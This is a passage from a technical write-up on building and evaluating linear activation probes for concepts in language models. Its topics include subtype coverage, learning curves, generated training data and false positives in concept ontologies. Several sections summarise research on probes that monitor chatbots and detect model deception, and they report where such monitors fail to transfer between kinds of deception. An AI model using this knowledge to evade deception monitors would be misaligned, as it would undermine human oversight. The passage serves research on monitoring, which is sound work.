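| Mammals only | (3, 1) | 5 | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Half mammals, half insects | (1.5, 2.5) | 4.25 | 78% | 95% | 86% |

The two classifiers have similar false positive rates, at 10% and 12%. The second has lower recall on mammals because its single direction has to detect two different groups. A test set containing only mammals would favour the first classifier. The first would also have higher recall in real use if 95% of the animal texts were about mammals, at about 88% compared with 79% for the second. How much coverage a classifier needs depends on the texts it will be used on.

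More examples improve coverage only if the source contains the missing subtypes. If 2% of a source's animal texts are about insects, 50 random positives have a 36% chance of including none (0.98⁵⁰). With 500 positives, that chance is less than 1 in 20,000.

### Missing subtypes and contexts in real data

In *BREEDS*, Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) measured how well image networks recognize subtypes missing from their training data. They grouped ImageNet's narrow classes into broad ones, such as *mammal* and *appliance*, using an edited version of WordNet's hierarchy. They then randomly split the narrow classes within each broad class, trained networks on one part and tested them on the other. Accuracy fell by more than 30% in most cases, while people doing a simplified version of the task lost very little accuracy.

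The group also retrained only the last layer, a linear classifier on the network's features, using photographs of the new subclasses. Accuracy rose considerably, though not to the level of networks trained on those subclasses from the start. The features therefore already contained useful information about subclasses the network had never been trained on. A language model has usually processed plenty of text about insects before anyone trains an *animal* classifier on its activations, so leaving a subtype out of the classifier's training examples may reduce accuracy less.

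Training examples can also lack some of the contexts in which a concept appears. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) compares two image collections that both use the label *bedroom*. Photographs in the first tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room visible, while those in the second show whole bedrooms. A classifier trained on the first collection could learn to detect sleeping people and animals instead of bedrooms.

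Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, studied the effects of the number and variety of text examples separately. Their linear classifiers judge whether an answer is factually correct. A logistic regression trained on one dataset, TruthfulQA, was 82% accurate on new questions from that dataset but only 54% accurate on eight other datasets. When trained on 41 datasets from 14 types of task, it was 69% accurate on the same eight, although the training data included none of their task types. Accuracy generally rose with the number of task types, but training on 10 examples per dataset worked about as well as training on 800.

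Ten examples from each of 41 datasets still add up to 410 examples. The group also used 100 validation examples per dataset to choose which parts of the model to read. Adding training examples from the eight test datasets raised accuracy to 79%, so the original 14 task types did not cover everything that was useful for the test datasets.

### Learning curves for three concepts

A learning curve shows how a classifier's score changes with the number of training examples. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, plotted such curves for three concepts that someone monitoring a chatbot might want to detect:

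- *high-stakes*: a lot depends on the situation in the conversation
- *harmful*: the assistant's reply could harm a person
- *instruction*: the reply does what the user asked

Four language models wrote the training conversations from either a general prompt, with a definition and one example, or a detailed prompt that also described the kinds of conversation in the tests. Checkervarty trained classifiers on 10 to 590 of these conversations, with equal numbers of positives and negatives and several random draws at each size. The classifiers score each token linearly and combine the scores in a weighted average. The tests are 14 sets of conversations from other sources, four each for *high-stakes* and *harmful* and six for *instruction*.

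With the detailed prompt on Gemma 3 27B, cutting the training set from 590 examples to 80 cost *high-stakes* classifiers 0.01 to 0.02 in AUROC and *harmful* ones 0.01 to 0.06. For *instruction*, the cost was 0.08 to 0.21. To compare whole curves, Checkervarty fitted this formula to each:

AUROC(n) = L + (U − L)/(1 + (n/m)^(−k))

L is the starting level, U is the level the curve approaches, and k is its steepness. The half-gain size, m, is the number of examples that gives half of the improvement from L to U. The median m was 22 for both *high-stakes* and *harmful*, and 164 for *instruction*. For example, if L = 0.6, U = 0.9 and k = 1, 80 examples would give an AUROC of 0.84 with m = 22 and 0.70 with m = 164.

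The concept and the test set together explain 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a logarithmic scale), while the choice of generator, monitored model and prompt explains less than 10%. The concepts ranked in broadly the same order on three smaller models.

*Instruction* could need more data because each kind of conversation is harder to learn, or because examples of one kind don't help with the others. To find out which, Checkervarty trained classifiers for each test set on examples of its own kind, on a mixture of all kinds, and on the mixture without its own kind. He repeated the experiment with real conversations from the same sources as the tests. The medians were:

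| Measure | Training data | High-stakes | Harmful | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-gain size, own kind only | Generated | 7 | 7 | 11 |
| | Real | 12 | 9 | 17 |
| Half-gain size, all kinds mixed | Generated | 8 | 18 | 117 |
| | Real | 16 | 20 | 75 |
| Share of the gain that remains without the own kind | Generated | 95% | 90% | 67% |
| | Real | 95% | 76% | 51% |
| AUROC on the other kinds after training on one | Generated | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
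| | Real | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

Classifiers learn a single kind of example about equally fast for all three concepts, but the concepts differ when kinds are mixed. For *high-stakes*, a medical transcript helps the classifier with chatbot conversations, so nearly every example is useful. For *instruction*, an unjustified refusal helps little with replies that contradict a document, so each kind needs its own examples. Checkervarty attributes most of the gap between *instruction* and the other two concepts to this lack of transfer (79% with generated data, 66% with real data). The rest comes from differences in how fast the classifiers learn each kind.

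He turns the result into a rule for planning a dataset. If a concept has K kinds, and T is the AUROC on the other kinds after training on one, the mixed set needs about

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

times as many examples as a single kind. With perfect transfer (T = 1), R is 1. With none (T = 0.5), it is K. The rule came within a factor of two of the measured ratio for 12 of the 14 test sets with real data, and for 8 of 13 with generated data. It predicts which concepts need more data better than it predicts which test sets within a concept do.

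Many of the individual estimates are also very uncertain. For a third of the curves that rose, the 95% interval for the half-gain size spans more than a factor of ten. The training sizes also don't count the real labelled conversations that Checkervarty used to decide when to stop training. There were 290 to 1,908 of these per concept, from the same sources as the tests. A researcher with only 80 generated examples and no real ones might do worse.

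None of the three concepts comes from an ontology. The kinds of *high-stakes* conversation are somewhat like the subtypes of *animal*, because each is a different kind of positive example. The six kinds of *instruction* differ mainly in how a reply fails, so much of the variety is among the negative examples. Whether a reply follows an instruction also depends on its relation to the instruction, whereas a text about a beetle is about an animal whatever comes before it. This might make transfer between subtypes easier for ontology concepts, but the large drops in *BREEDS* are a reason for caution.

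### Few positives and many negatives

A narrow concept such as *poodle* has few positive examples but many negative ones. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* studies this situation for spam and dishonesty. The spam experiments used Enron emails and activations from Gemma 2 9B. The dishonesty experiments used MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to lie, and activations from Llama 3.3 70B.

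They compared training on a few positives and all available negatives (1,750 for spam, 340 for MASK) with training on equal numbers of each. They repeated each comparison with ten random seeds and always tested on balanced data. The table shows the change from using all the negatives, averaged over the five classifiers with the highest AUROC:

| Test | Positives in training | Change in AUROC | Change in recall at a 1% false positive rate |
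|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +9.3 points |
| Enron emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +1.5 points |
| MASK | 1–10 | +0.055 | +3.4 points |
| MASK | 50–150 | +0.007 | +4.1 points |
| Text messages, after training on emails | 1–10 | +0.012 | −3.1 points |
| Text messages, after training on emails | 50–150 | −0.011 | −5.9 points |

The AUROC results fit the variance formula above. Extra negatives remove up to half of the variance in the weights, which matters most when there are few positives and the variance is large. The extra emails didn't reliably help with text messages, and recall fell. More negatives from one source reduce sampling error but don't cover another source.

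The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on the real ones. Doubling the number of positives this way added 0.026 to the AUROC and 10.4 points to recall for the five best classifiers, about as much as doubling the number of real positives did. Tripling worked best on average across all 13 types of classifier tested. Multiplying the number by 10 or 20 made the results worse, especially when there were very few real emails. Some of the generated emails were nearly alike, so the later ones probably added little variety and gave more weight to the generator's style.

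Across the Qwen3 models, which range from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, classifiers on larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, but the trend wasn't entirely consistent. On text messages, for example, the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes did better than the 4-billion-parameter model.

The researchers kept only emails that the model itself classified correctly when asked whether they were spam, which favours the classifiers. They also describe spam as a relatively simple concept, so their results are most relevant to narrow concepts that the model knows well. They tested one layer per model, and they didn't test a shortage of negative examples, which is the problem with *Organism*.

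### Who wrote the training texts

Training on generated texts can limit a classifier's performance, however many are used. In Checkervarty's experiments, classifiers trained on real examples of the same kind as the test set reached a fitted final AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. With generated examples of that kind, the median for each of the three concepts was between 0.84 and 0.96, and adding more examples didn't make up the difference. "Real" is relative here, because some of the source collections contain templated refusals or text rewritten by a language model.

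Better prompts helped more than extra examples. In one experiment, Claude Opus 5 read the test set's files and wrote five prompts for generating similar conversations. The choice of prompt changed the final AUROC by up to 0.23, while the half-gain size barely changed among prompts that stayed close to the test set. These prompts are better than a researcher could normally expect, because Claude had read the test files. Abdelwahab and colleagues' generated contrast pairs could be similarly limited on other text.

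When a classifier monitors what a model writes, it matters whether that model also wrote the training examples. On-policy examples are responses that the monitored model produced itself. Off-policy examples come from another source, such as a person or a different model, and the monitored model only processes them. Its activations may differ between the two cases even if the topic is the same. The distinction matters less for a *dog* classifier applied to users' messages, because the monitored model doesn't write those messages in training or in use.

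Checkervarty reports that Kirch and colleagues found, in *The impact of off-policy training data on probe generalisation*, that the way training data is produced matters much more for some behaviours than for others. It mattered most for behaviours defined by the intent behind a response rather than its surface form. This suggests that it would affect a classifier for *deception* more than one for *dog*.

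Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained deception classifiers on off-policy text and tested them on the model's own responses. They used pairs of instructions, one asking the model to be honest and the other asking it to be deceptive, each followed by the same short factual statement, inserted as if the model had written it. The classifier was trained to distinguish the two instructions from the model's activations. The researchers left out the last five tokens so that the classifier couldn't rely on whether the statement turned out to be true.

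Researchers trained 2,000 classifiers on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of settings. The wording of the instruction pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. On Llama 3.3 70B, it explained 71.0%. These percentages depend partly on how much the researchers varied each setting. The sets of facts differed in subject and sentence structure, but changing the set did not change the kind of deception.

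On ten test sets, the default instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative reached 0.721, and choosing the best pair for each test set gave 0.797. That last figure is optimistic because the group chose the pairs using the test results, so they also generated test sets for 16 types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. The classifier trained for a given type beat the default on that type in 12 of the 16 cases, but ranked among the top three in only 8.

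The largest improvement was on one part of MASK, from 0.374 to 0.697. At 0.374, the default classifier tended to score honest responses higher than deceptive ones, and reversing its output would have given 0.626. Classifiers trained on data like the test data reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets, so the activations contained information that the instruction pairs partly missed.

Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that classifiers trained on spontaneous deception had nearly perfect accuracy on deception the model was told to carry out. Classifiers trained on instructed deception to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty did no better than chance on spontaneous cases. If a classifier is trained on instructed deception, its success on other instructed examples is therefore weak evidence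 that it will work on spontaneous ones.

For an ontology concept, one instruction in a pair could ask the model to keep dogs in mind and the other cats, while it processes the same neutral sentence. The deception results suggest that varying the instructions, for example by naming different breeds and settings, would help more than adding neutral sentences. This is an inference, because Natarajan and colleagues studied only deception.

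### The same budget for every concept

Collections with many concepts often give each one the same number of examples, as HatCat does. *PoolBench* (2026) aims for 700 training texts per class, and only *depression* fell short, because its source ran out of texts. AxBench uses 144 training texts per concept. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.946 on AxBench for both the difference of means and a linear classifier.

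That average can't show whether 144 texts are enough for a broad ontology concept. The concepts in *AxBench* (2025) vary in breadth, from rental services and their equipment to statements about the nature and condition of entities, but they aren't arranged in a hierarchy. An average over all of them would hide a problem with the broadest ones.

None of the experiments above measures transfer between the subtypes of an ontology concept. What follows for an ontology is therefore an inference from other concepts. Suppose that each kind of text has a half-gain size of 10, close to what Checkervarty found, and that *poodle* has one kind while *animal* has 30. His rule and the learning-curve formula, with k = 1, then give the share of the possible gain that 100 training examples would achieve:

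| Concept | Kinds | Transfer between kinds (T) | Half-gain size | Share of the gain with 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 1 | Not applicable | 10 | 91% |
| Animal, good transfer | 30 | 0.98 | 22 | 82% |
| Animal, poor transfer | 30 | 0.80 | 126 | 44% |

Giving every concept the same number of examples would do little harm if a classifier trained on mammals also worked on insects and fish. If it didn't, narrow concepts would have an advantage, and some of the difference in accuracy between *animal* and *poodle* would be due to the equal budget. The calculation applies the rule well beyond the four to six kinds that Checkervarty tested. It also assumes that *poodle* is easy to separate from its negative examples. A *poodle* classifier that has to reject beagles may need far more than 100 examples.

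The test set could hide this problem. If one model writes 50 training texts and 20 test texts about animals, and nearly all of them are about mammals, the classifier will get a good score without being tested on insects.

Texts labelled with a concept can also serve as positives for the broader concepts above it in the hierarchy, which improves coverage without any new writing. For example, 10 texts from each of 30 kinds of animal would give *animal* 300 positives. Santurkar and colleagues found that the part of WordNet under *dog* is 25 times as large as the part under *cat*. Taking the same number of texts from every descendant would therefore produce far more about dogs than about cats. Taking equal numbers from broader branches, such as mammals, birds and insects, would avoid this.

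The researcher can then train on one branch at a time and test on the others. Where transfer is good, a few texts per branch should be enough, and the remaining texts can come from branches that the others don't cover. The tests should include texts from a different source, because the descendants' pooled texts cover more subtypes but are all in the same generator's style.

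## What false positives mean when a concept is broad

Suppose an *organism* classifier outputs "present" for a sentence that a labeller marked as negative: "Leave the dough in a warm place until it has doubled in size." This counts as a false positive, but the label may be wrong, because live yeast makes the dough rise, and yeast is an organism. Such cases are common for *organism* but rare for *poodle*, because people write about food, medicine and soil without mentioning the organisms in them, while a text that involves a poodle nearly always mentions it.

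### Five kinds of false positive

A detection on a text with a negative label can have five explanations:

| Explanation | Example for *organism* | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The concept is present but unlabelled | The rising dough, where the text doesn't name the yeast | A reader who knows the definition but not the classifier's output marks the text "present" |
| A descendant implies the concept | "Add a sachet of live yeast", labelled *yeast* but not *organism* | The ontology has a chain of links from *yeast* to *organism* |
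| The topic is related, but nothing in the text is a member | "Heat the empty oven to 220 degrees" | The reader marks the text "absent", and the classifier also flags other texts about baking equipment |
| A word has another sense | "The plant turns out 4,000 loaves an hour" | The score falls when "factory" replaces "plant" |
| The classifier is simply wrong | "Tighten the four bolts under the desk" | The reader marks the text "absent", and neither its topic nor its wording has a link to living things |

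The dough and the sachet of yeast were mislabeled, so correcting their labels turns both detections into true positives. The other three detections are real false positives and need different fixes. Negative training examples about kitchens would help with the oven, and examples about factories would help with the plant. Fixing the desk error requires finding what its text has in common with the training positives, such as the style of one generator.

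Which examples count as false positives depends on how the concept is defined. If the rule counts any living thing that a text mentions or clearly implies, the dough is positive and a baked loaf is negative, because baking kills the yeast. A sack of wheat is harder to label, since many of the grains could still sprout. Repeated relabelling, which Abdelwahab and colleagues used to refine their definitions, would reveal such cases. The researcher should decide how to label them before looking at the classifier's outputs, which may otherwise bias the decision in the classifier's favour.

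Whether the text meets the definition and what caused its high score are separate questions. A researcher can test the cause by editing the text. If the score for a bread recipe falls when baking powder replaces yeast, the classifier probably depends on the yeast. If the score stays high, the classifier may be detecting recipes and have been right about the original text by chance.

Looking up the ontology's links is the easiest check, because a program can do it for every text, but it can miss cases. For example, an ontology may have separate entries for yeast as a fungus and yeast as a leavening agent. If a labeller chooses the leavening agent, and the ontology lists it as a substance rather than an organism, the lookup won't show that the text mentions an organism.

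### How unlabelled positives raise the error rate

Let B be the share of labelled negatives that really contain the concept. The classifier detects a share T of these hidden positives, where T is its recall, and flags a share F of the true negatives. The false positive rate that the test reports is then

measured false positive rate = (1 − B)F + BT

With F = 0.02, T = 0.90 and B = 0.10, this is 0.018 + 0.090 = 0.108. The true rate is 2%, but the test reports almost 11%, and about five sixths of the counted errors (0.090 of 0.108) are correct detections. The effect depends heavily on B:

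| Hidden positives among the labelled negatives (B) | Measured false positive rate | Share of counted errors that are correct detections |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 4% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 31% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 83% |
| 30% | 28.4% | 95% |

If a researcher searches a random collection for the word "poodle" and labels everything else negative, only a tiny share of the negatives will be hidden positives. With the word "organism", that share would be very large. Two classifiers with the same true error rate would get very different scores, and the broad concept would look much harder to detect.

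Hidden positives can also make a worse classifier look better. Suppose a second *organism* classifier has a recall of 60% and a true false positive rate of 4%. With B = 0.10, its measured false positive rate is 0.036 + 0.060 = 0.096, which is lower than the first classifier's 0.108. The measured rate is lower only because the second classifier misses more of the organisms that the labeller also missed.

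A researcher who knows B can solve the formula for F:

F = (measured rate − BT)/(1 − B)

*Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that a similar correction works for whole precision-recall and receiver operating characteristic curves, given the shares of positives and negatives in the unlabelled data. But the result is very sensitive to B. In the example, the correct value of 0.10 gives F = 0.02, but an estimate of 0.08 would give 0.039 and an estimate of 0.12 would give zero.

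### Learning from positive and unlabelled texts

A researcher can also treat the other texts as unlabelled rather than as negatives, which is called positive-unlabelled learning. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) proved the result behind many positive-unlabelled methods.

They start with a classifier trained in the ordinary way to separate labelled positives from everything else. Its output, g, estimates the chance that a text has a positive label. The researcher wants f, the chance that the text is positive. A text can only have a positive label if it is positive and the labeller also caught it. If labellers catch the same share c of every sort of positive, then g = c × f, so

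f = g/c

For example, if labellers catch 60% of organism texts, a text with an output of 0.3 has a 50% chance of being an organism text. A threshold of 0.5 on f therefore corresponds to 0.3 on g, which agrees with Menon and colleagues' threshold for one-sided label errors. Both f and g put the texts in the same order, so a researcher who only needs a ranking can use g directly.

To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average g over the labelled positives in a validation set. They tested this on artificial data with 1,000 negatives and 500 positives, with labels on 20% of the positives. The estimate was 0.193, close to the true 0.2, although the validation set had only 20 labelled examples. The derivation assumes that each labelled positive can be identified with certainty from its activation. If c is 0.6 but f averages 0.9 over the labelled positives, g will average 0.54, so the estimate of c will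 be too low.

Elkan and Noto's other method retrains the classifier with each unlabelled text counted twice, once as a positive with weight

((1 − c)/c) × g/(1 − g)

and once as a negative with the remaining weight. With c = 0.6 and g = 0.3, the text counts as 29% positive and 71% negative. The positive weight is below f = 50% because the missing label is itself some evidence that the text is negative.

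They tested both methods on protein records. The positives were 2,453 records from a specialised database of proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. The unlabelled examples were 4,906 records drawn at random from a general protein database. In earlier work, the group had checked the unlabelled records by hand and found 348 real positives, so B was about 7%. All the classifiers were linear support vector machines:

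| Training | Accuracy | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels for every record | 96.0% | 0.947 | 0.991 |
| Unlabelled records as negatives, outputs divided by c | 95.0% | 0.931 | 0.990 |
| Unlabelled records counted twice | 95.7% | 0.942 | 0.990 |
| Best earlier method, with tuned weights | 94.7% | 0.928 | 0.990 |

Dividing by c doesn't affect the AUROC, so a classifier that treated the hidden positives as negatives would also have scored 0.990. The hidden positives hardly affected the ranking. This was a fairly easy case because 88% of the positives had labels and the two classes were nearly separable.

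Elkan and Noto also explain that when positives and unlabelled examples come from separate collections, the data alone can't establish how common the positives are. Many concept classifiers are trained this way, with generated positives and random negatives, so estimating B requires an extra assumption or a hand check.

### Why the assumption fails for atypical members

The formula f = g/c holds only if labellers catch every kind of positive equally often. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) argues that most data of this kind doesn't meet this condition, for example because people label the more obvious positives. For *organism*, labellers will catch nearly every text about a horse but few about yeast.

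Here is an invented example:

| Texts about | Share of organism texts | Share that labellers catch |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 70% | 95% |
| Plants | 20% | 80% |
| Microbes | 10% | 10% |

Overall, labellers correctly label 83.5% of organism texts, so c = 0.835. For a text that is clearly about yeast, a classifier that fits these labels well outputs 0.10. Dividing by c gives 0.12, so the corrected output is still "absent", although the text is certainly positive. The ranking is also wrong, because a text with only a 30% chance of being about an animal gets an output of about 0.29 and ranks above the yeast text.

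Texts about microbes are a tenth of the organism texts in this example but more than half of the hidden positives. This also undermines the earlier calculation of the measured false positive rate, because researchers usually estimate T from labelled positives, which are mostly about animals. If the classifier detects 90% of the labelled positives but only half of the hidden ones, the measured rate with B = 0.10 is 0.068 instead of 0.108.

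A milder case occurs when labellers miss positives only because they resemble negatives. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of diseases with few symptoms, which doctors are less likely to diagnose. If a positive's chance of being labelled depends only on how clear-cut it is, and clearer positives are more likely to be labelled, the ranking by g is still correct, but dividing by a single c is not. The yeast text doesn't fit this case, because the activation may clearly indicate yeast even though the labeller didn't think of it as an organism.

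Researchers rarely know the labelling rate for each text. If they did, they could divide by that rate instead of the average, and 0.10/0.10 would give the yeast text its correct value of 1. Bekker and colleagues found that allowing for biased labelling improved classifiers even when the cause of the bias was unknown. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* addresses the same problem with a different assumption about how the labels arise. With an ontology, a researcher can use a simpler approximation, hand-checking some texts from each branch, such as animals, plants and microbes, and estimating a separate c for each.

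### Missing annotations in the Gene Ontology

Biologists have studied this problem most thoroughly, in programs that predict protein functions. The labels come from the Gene Ontology, whose terms form a hierarchy like WordNet's. A protein with a specific function also has all the broader functions above it in the hierarchy. *Predicting protein function via downward random walks on a gene ontology* calls this the true path rule.

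Databases record the functions that researchers have found in proteins. *Negative Example Selection for Protein Function Prediction* (Youngs, Penfold-Brown and colleagues, 2014) points out that databases rarely record that a protein lacks a function. A missing annotation therefore isn't evidence that the function is missing, a principle known as the open world assumption. *Phylogenetic Profiling* warns that counting every prediction without a matching annotation as a false positive gives biased results. *Mining GO Annotations for Improving Annotation Consistency* estimated that 64% of the proteins in UniProtKB, a major protein database, had incomplete annotations.

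*Characterizing the state of the art* (Gillis and Pavlidis, 2013) describes the first Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), a competition for prediction programs. Participants predicted functions for about 47,000 proteins that had no well-supported annotations. After six months, about 750 of the proteins had new annotations, and the organisers scored the predictions against those. A prediction that an experiment confirmed in the seventh month would already have counted as an error.

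Some correct predictions that are counted as false positives are easy to find. *Evaluating a variety of text-mined features for automatic protein function prediction* describes a program that linked the protein CERS2 to the production of ceramides, a class of fats. The database had no such annotation, so the prediction counted as a false positive, but a published paper had already described CERS2's role in making ceramides. The researchers found this and a similar case by looking through false positives where the literature mentions the protein and the function in the same sentence. Two examples chosen this way show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

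Gillis and Pavlidis cite a better estimate from an earlier competition, Mousefunc. Its assessors checked 36 high-scoring apparent false positives by hand and found support in the literature for around 60% of them. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 74%. It would also help to know how often the same search finds support for low-scoring predictions.

*Benchmarking gene ontology function predictions using negative annotations* (2020) concludes that CAFA's definition of a false positive led to systematic underestimates of precision. Its remedy is a test set with equal numbers of positive and negative annotations, with negatives taken from expert judgements about families of related proteins. For concept classifiers, the equivalent is a set of texts that people have read and judged to lack the concept, instead of texts that have no label for it.

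This is much easier with texts than with proteins. A reader with a good definition can usually decide in seconds whether a text involves an organism, while finding out whether a protein has a particular function may take years of laboratory work.

### Scoring with the hierarchy

Calling a poodle a beagle is a smaller mistake than calling it a brick, but ordinary scoring counts these false positives as equally wrong. CAFA gave partial credit by expanding the prediction and the correct answer to include all their ancestors in the ontology, then comparing the two sets.

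For a text about a poodle, the correct set is {poodle, dog, animal, organism}. If the output is *beagle*, the predicted set is {beagle, dog, animal, organism}. Three concepts are in both sets, so precision is 3/4 (three of the four predicted concepts are correct) and recall is also 3/4 (three of the four correct concepts are predicted). The last column below gives the Lin similarity between the output and *poodle*, using information content from the small hierarchy:

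| Output for a poodle text | Precision | Recall | Lin similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| poodle | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| dog | 1 | 3/4 | 0.48 |
| beagle | 3/4 | 3/4 | 0.32 |
| animal | 1 | 1/2 | 0.24 |
| organism | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |

*Organism* has perfect precision as a label for a poodle but is almost useless as a description of one. Gillis and Pavlidis found that giving credit for such broad terms was a serious flaw in CAFA's scoring. The top term for molecular functions is "molecular function", which is true of every protein in that part of the test. A program that predicted only this term would have scored 0.19. Recall didn't lower the score much, because the proteins had only 7.3 terms each on average, including ancestor terms.

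Gillis and Pavlidis scored a baseline that gives every protein the same list of functions, ordered by how common each one is. Only six of the 18 programs they evaluated beat it on molecular functions, and three did on biological processes. BLAST, which here copied the annotations of the protein with the most similar sequence, scored 0.19 on biological processes, compared with 0.31 for the baseline. When they instead ranked the proteins for each function, BLAST had an average AUROC of 0.75, while the baseline had exactly 0.5 because it can't distinguish one protein from another.

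Lin similarity avoids this flaw by giving no credit for the top concept. Gillis and Pavlidis used it and a related measure and estimated that at most 15% of the predictions were informative.

A researcher with thousands of yes-or-no classifiers can score all their outputs for a text in the same way. Even if the *beagle* detection gets partial credit, someone who needs to find beagles should still be able to see that it is a false positive for *beagle*.

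### The level at which a confusion disappears

Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, use the hierarchy to diagnose errors instead of scoring them. They add up a model's probabilities for specific concepts to get the probability of each broader one, and check whether its uncertainty disappears further up. They measure uncertainty as entropy, which in bits is

H = −Σ v log₂ v

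where the v are the probabilities of the concepts at one level. Entropy is zero when one concept has all the probability.

In three of their examples, an image network splits its probability among three classes roughly 60/20/20, which gives an entropy of about 1.37 bits. In one, all three classes are kinds of tree. One level up the hierarchy, *tree* has all the probability and the entropy falls to zero, so the uncertainty is only about the species. In another, the classes belong to three unrelated groups, including *fruit and vegetables* and *large omnivores and herbivores*, and moving up a level doesn't reduce the entropy.

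For the remaining photograph, the network splits its probability between shark, whale and dolphin. If shark has the 60%, the next level up has 60% for *fish* and 40% for *aquatic mammals*, with an entropy of 0.97 bits. This split is reasonable, since the three animals look alike in a small photograph, but the hierarchy groups them by biology. A mismatch with the hierarchy can therefore be due to the hierarchy as well as the model.

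The network was a ResNet20 with 67.7% accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. For photographs of babies, boys, girls, men and women, grouping those five classes as *people* removed 74% of its uncertainty. Most of its mistakes, however, occurred when its uncertainty was spread across more than one broader group. Predictions confined to one class or one broader group made up nearly half of all its decisions but only 18% of its mistakes. In about half of the mistakes, the uncertainty was spread across four or more unrelated concepts.

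The method needs probabilities that add up to 1, which separate yes-or-no classifiers don't provide. A simple substitute is to move up from the falsely detected concept until reaching one that the text does contain. A *beagle* detection on a poodle text becomes correct at *dog*, and one on an oak text only at *organism*. A false positive for a top-level concept, such as the *organism* detection on the bread dough, can't be a near miss of this kind because there is no broader concept to move up to. For the dough, the researcher can instead check whether the classifier for a narrower concept, such as *yeast* or *fungus*, also outputs "present". Agreement between the classifiers is useful evidence but not proof, since classifiers trained on similar texts may share their mistakes.

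### When every error has an excuse

Boggust and colleagues also applied their method to older language models that complete sentences about people's occupations. The broad concept *professional* received some probability on all 4,994 inputs. One of the experts who reviewed the results suspected that the word appeared too often in the training data outside the context of occupations, in sentences that simply call somebody "a professional".

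A detector for a broad concept gives its users little information, even when it is right. If 95% of emails mention a person, a program that labels every email "organism" has a precision of 95%. Each correct detection carries 0.07 bits of information, compared with about 10 bits for a concept present in one email in a thousand.

The measured false positive rate alone doesn't show whether such a detector or its labels are at fault. With a recall of 0.90, a measured rate of 10.8% fits a good classifier with F = 0.02 and B = 0.10. It also fits one that never flags a true negative, with F = 0 and B = 0.12, and a poor one with F = 0.108 and no label errors. For *organism*, one can argue that almost any flagged text was mislabelled, since the desk is made of wood, the shirt is made of cotton, and somebody wrote the instructions for the oven. Gillis and Pavlidis similarly argue that, unless a gene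 has to be more involved in a function than other genes are, one could say that every gene has every function in some weak or indirect sense.

A blind audit, like the one described earlier for test labels, can check whether the false positives do contain the concept. The researcher draws one random sample from the labelled negatives that the classifier flagged and another from those it didn't, then shuffles them together. Readers judge each text without knowing which sample it came from. If they mark a text "present", they also underline the words that mention or imply an organism. The unflagged texts are a control for readers who mark "present" too readily.

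With 10,000 labelled negatives, the possible results look quite different:

| Situation | Marked "present" among flagged texts | Marked "present" among unflagged texts |
|---|---|---|
| Labels were missing (F = 0.02, B = 0.10, T = 0.90) | 83% | 1% |
| Labels were correct and the classifier was wrong (F = 0.108, B = 0) | 0% | 0% |
| The classifier was wrong, but readers find an organism in half of all texts | 50% | 50% |

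Suppose the classifier flags 1,080 of the 10,000 texts, and the readers judge 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. They mark 167 of the flagged texts "present", which is 83.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 88%. They also mark 2 of the unflagged texts "present". Applying these rates to all 10,000 texts gives about 902 hidden positives among the flagged texts and 89 among the 8,920 unflagged ones, so B is about 9.9%. The other 178 flagged texts are real false positives out of about 9,009 true negatives, so F is about 2%.

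The estimate for the unflagged texts is less reliable. Two positives out of 200 is consistent with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3.6%, or roughly 25 to 320 hidden positives. The classifier's recall on the hidden positives could therefore be between about 74% and 97%. A researcher who mainly wants to measure recall should have the readers judge more unflagged texts.

Once the readers have finished, the researcher can reveal the classifier's outputs and sort the remaining false positives by cause. If most are about related topics, such as ovens and leather shoes, the classifier probably needs harder negatives. If most involve ambiguous words like "plant", it needs more examples of their other senses.

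### Alarms from thousands of classifiers

Even a low false positive rate adds up when many classifiers run at once. HatCat's *sumo-wordnet-v4* list has 7,269 concepts. If all of them were absent from an input and each classifier had a false positive rate of 1%, the input would produce about 73 false alarms on average:

| Level | Concepts | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 5 | 0.05 |
| Second | 56 | 0.6 |
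| Third | 1,037 | 10.4 |
| Fourth | 2,069 | 20.7 |
| Bottom | 4,102 | 41.0 |

The 1% false positive rate is an assumption. Every real text also contains some of the listed concepts, such as *PhysicalWorld* or *Information*, but this barely changes the number of false detections. If a text contained 30 of the concepts and recall were 90%, the classifiers would produce 27 correct detections and 72 false ones, so only 27% of the detections would be correct. Correlated errors would tend to cluster in the same texts, but they wouldn't change the average number of false detections.

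People disagree most about the labels for broad concepts. Most alarms still come from narrow concepts because there are more of them, and the two lowest levels of the ontology account for 85% of the total.

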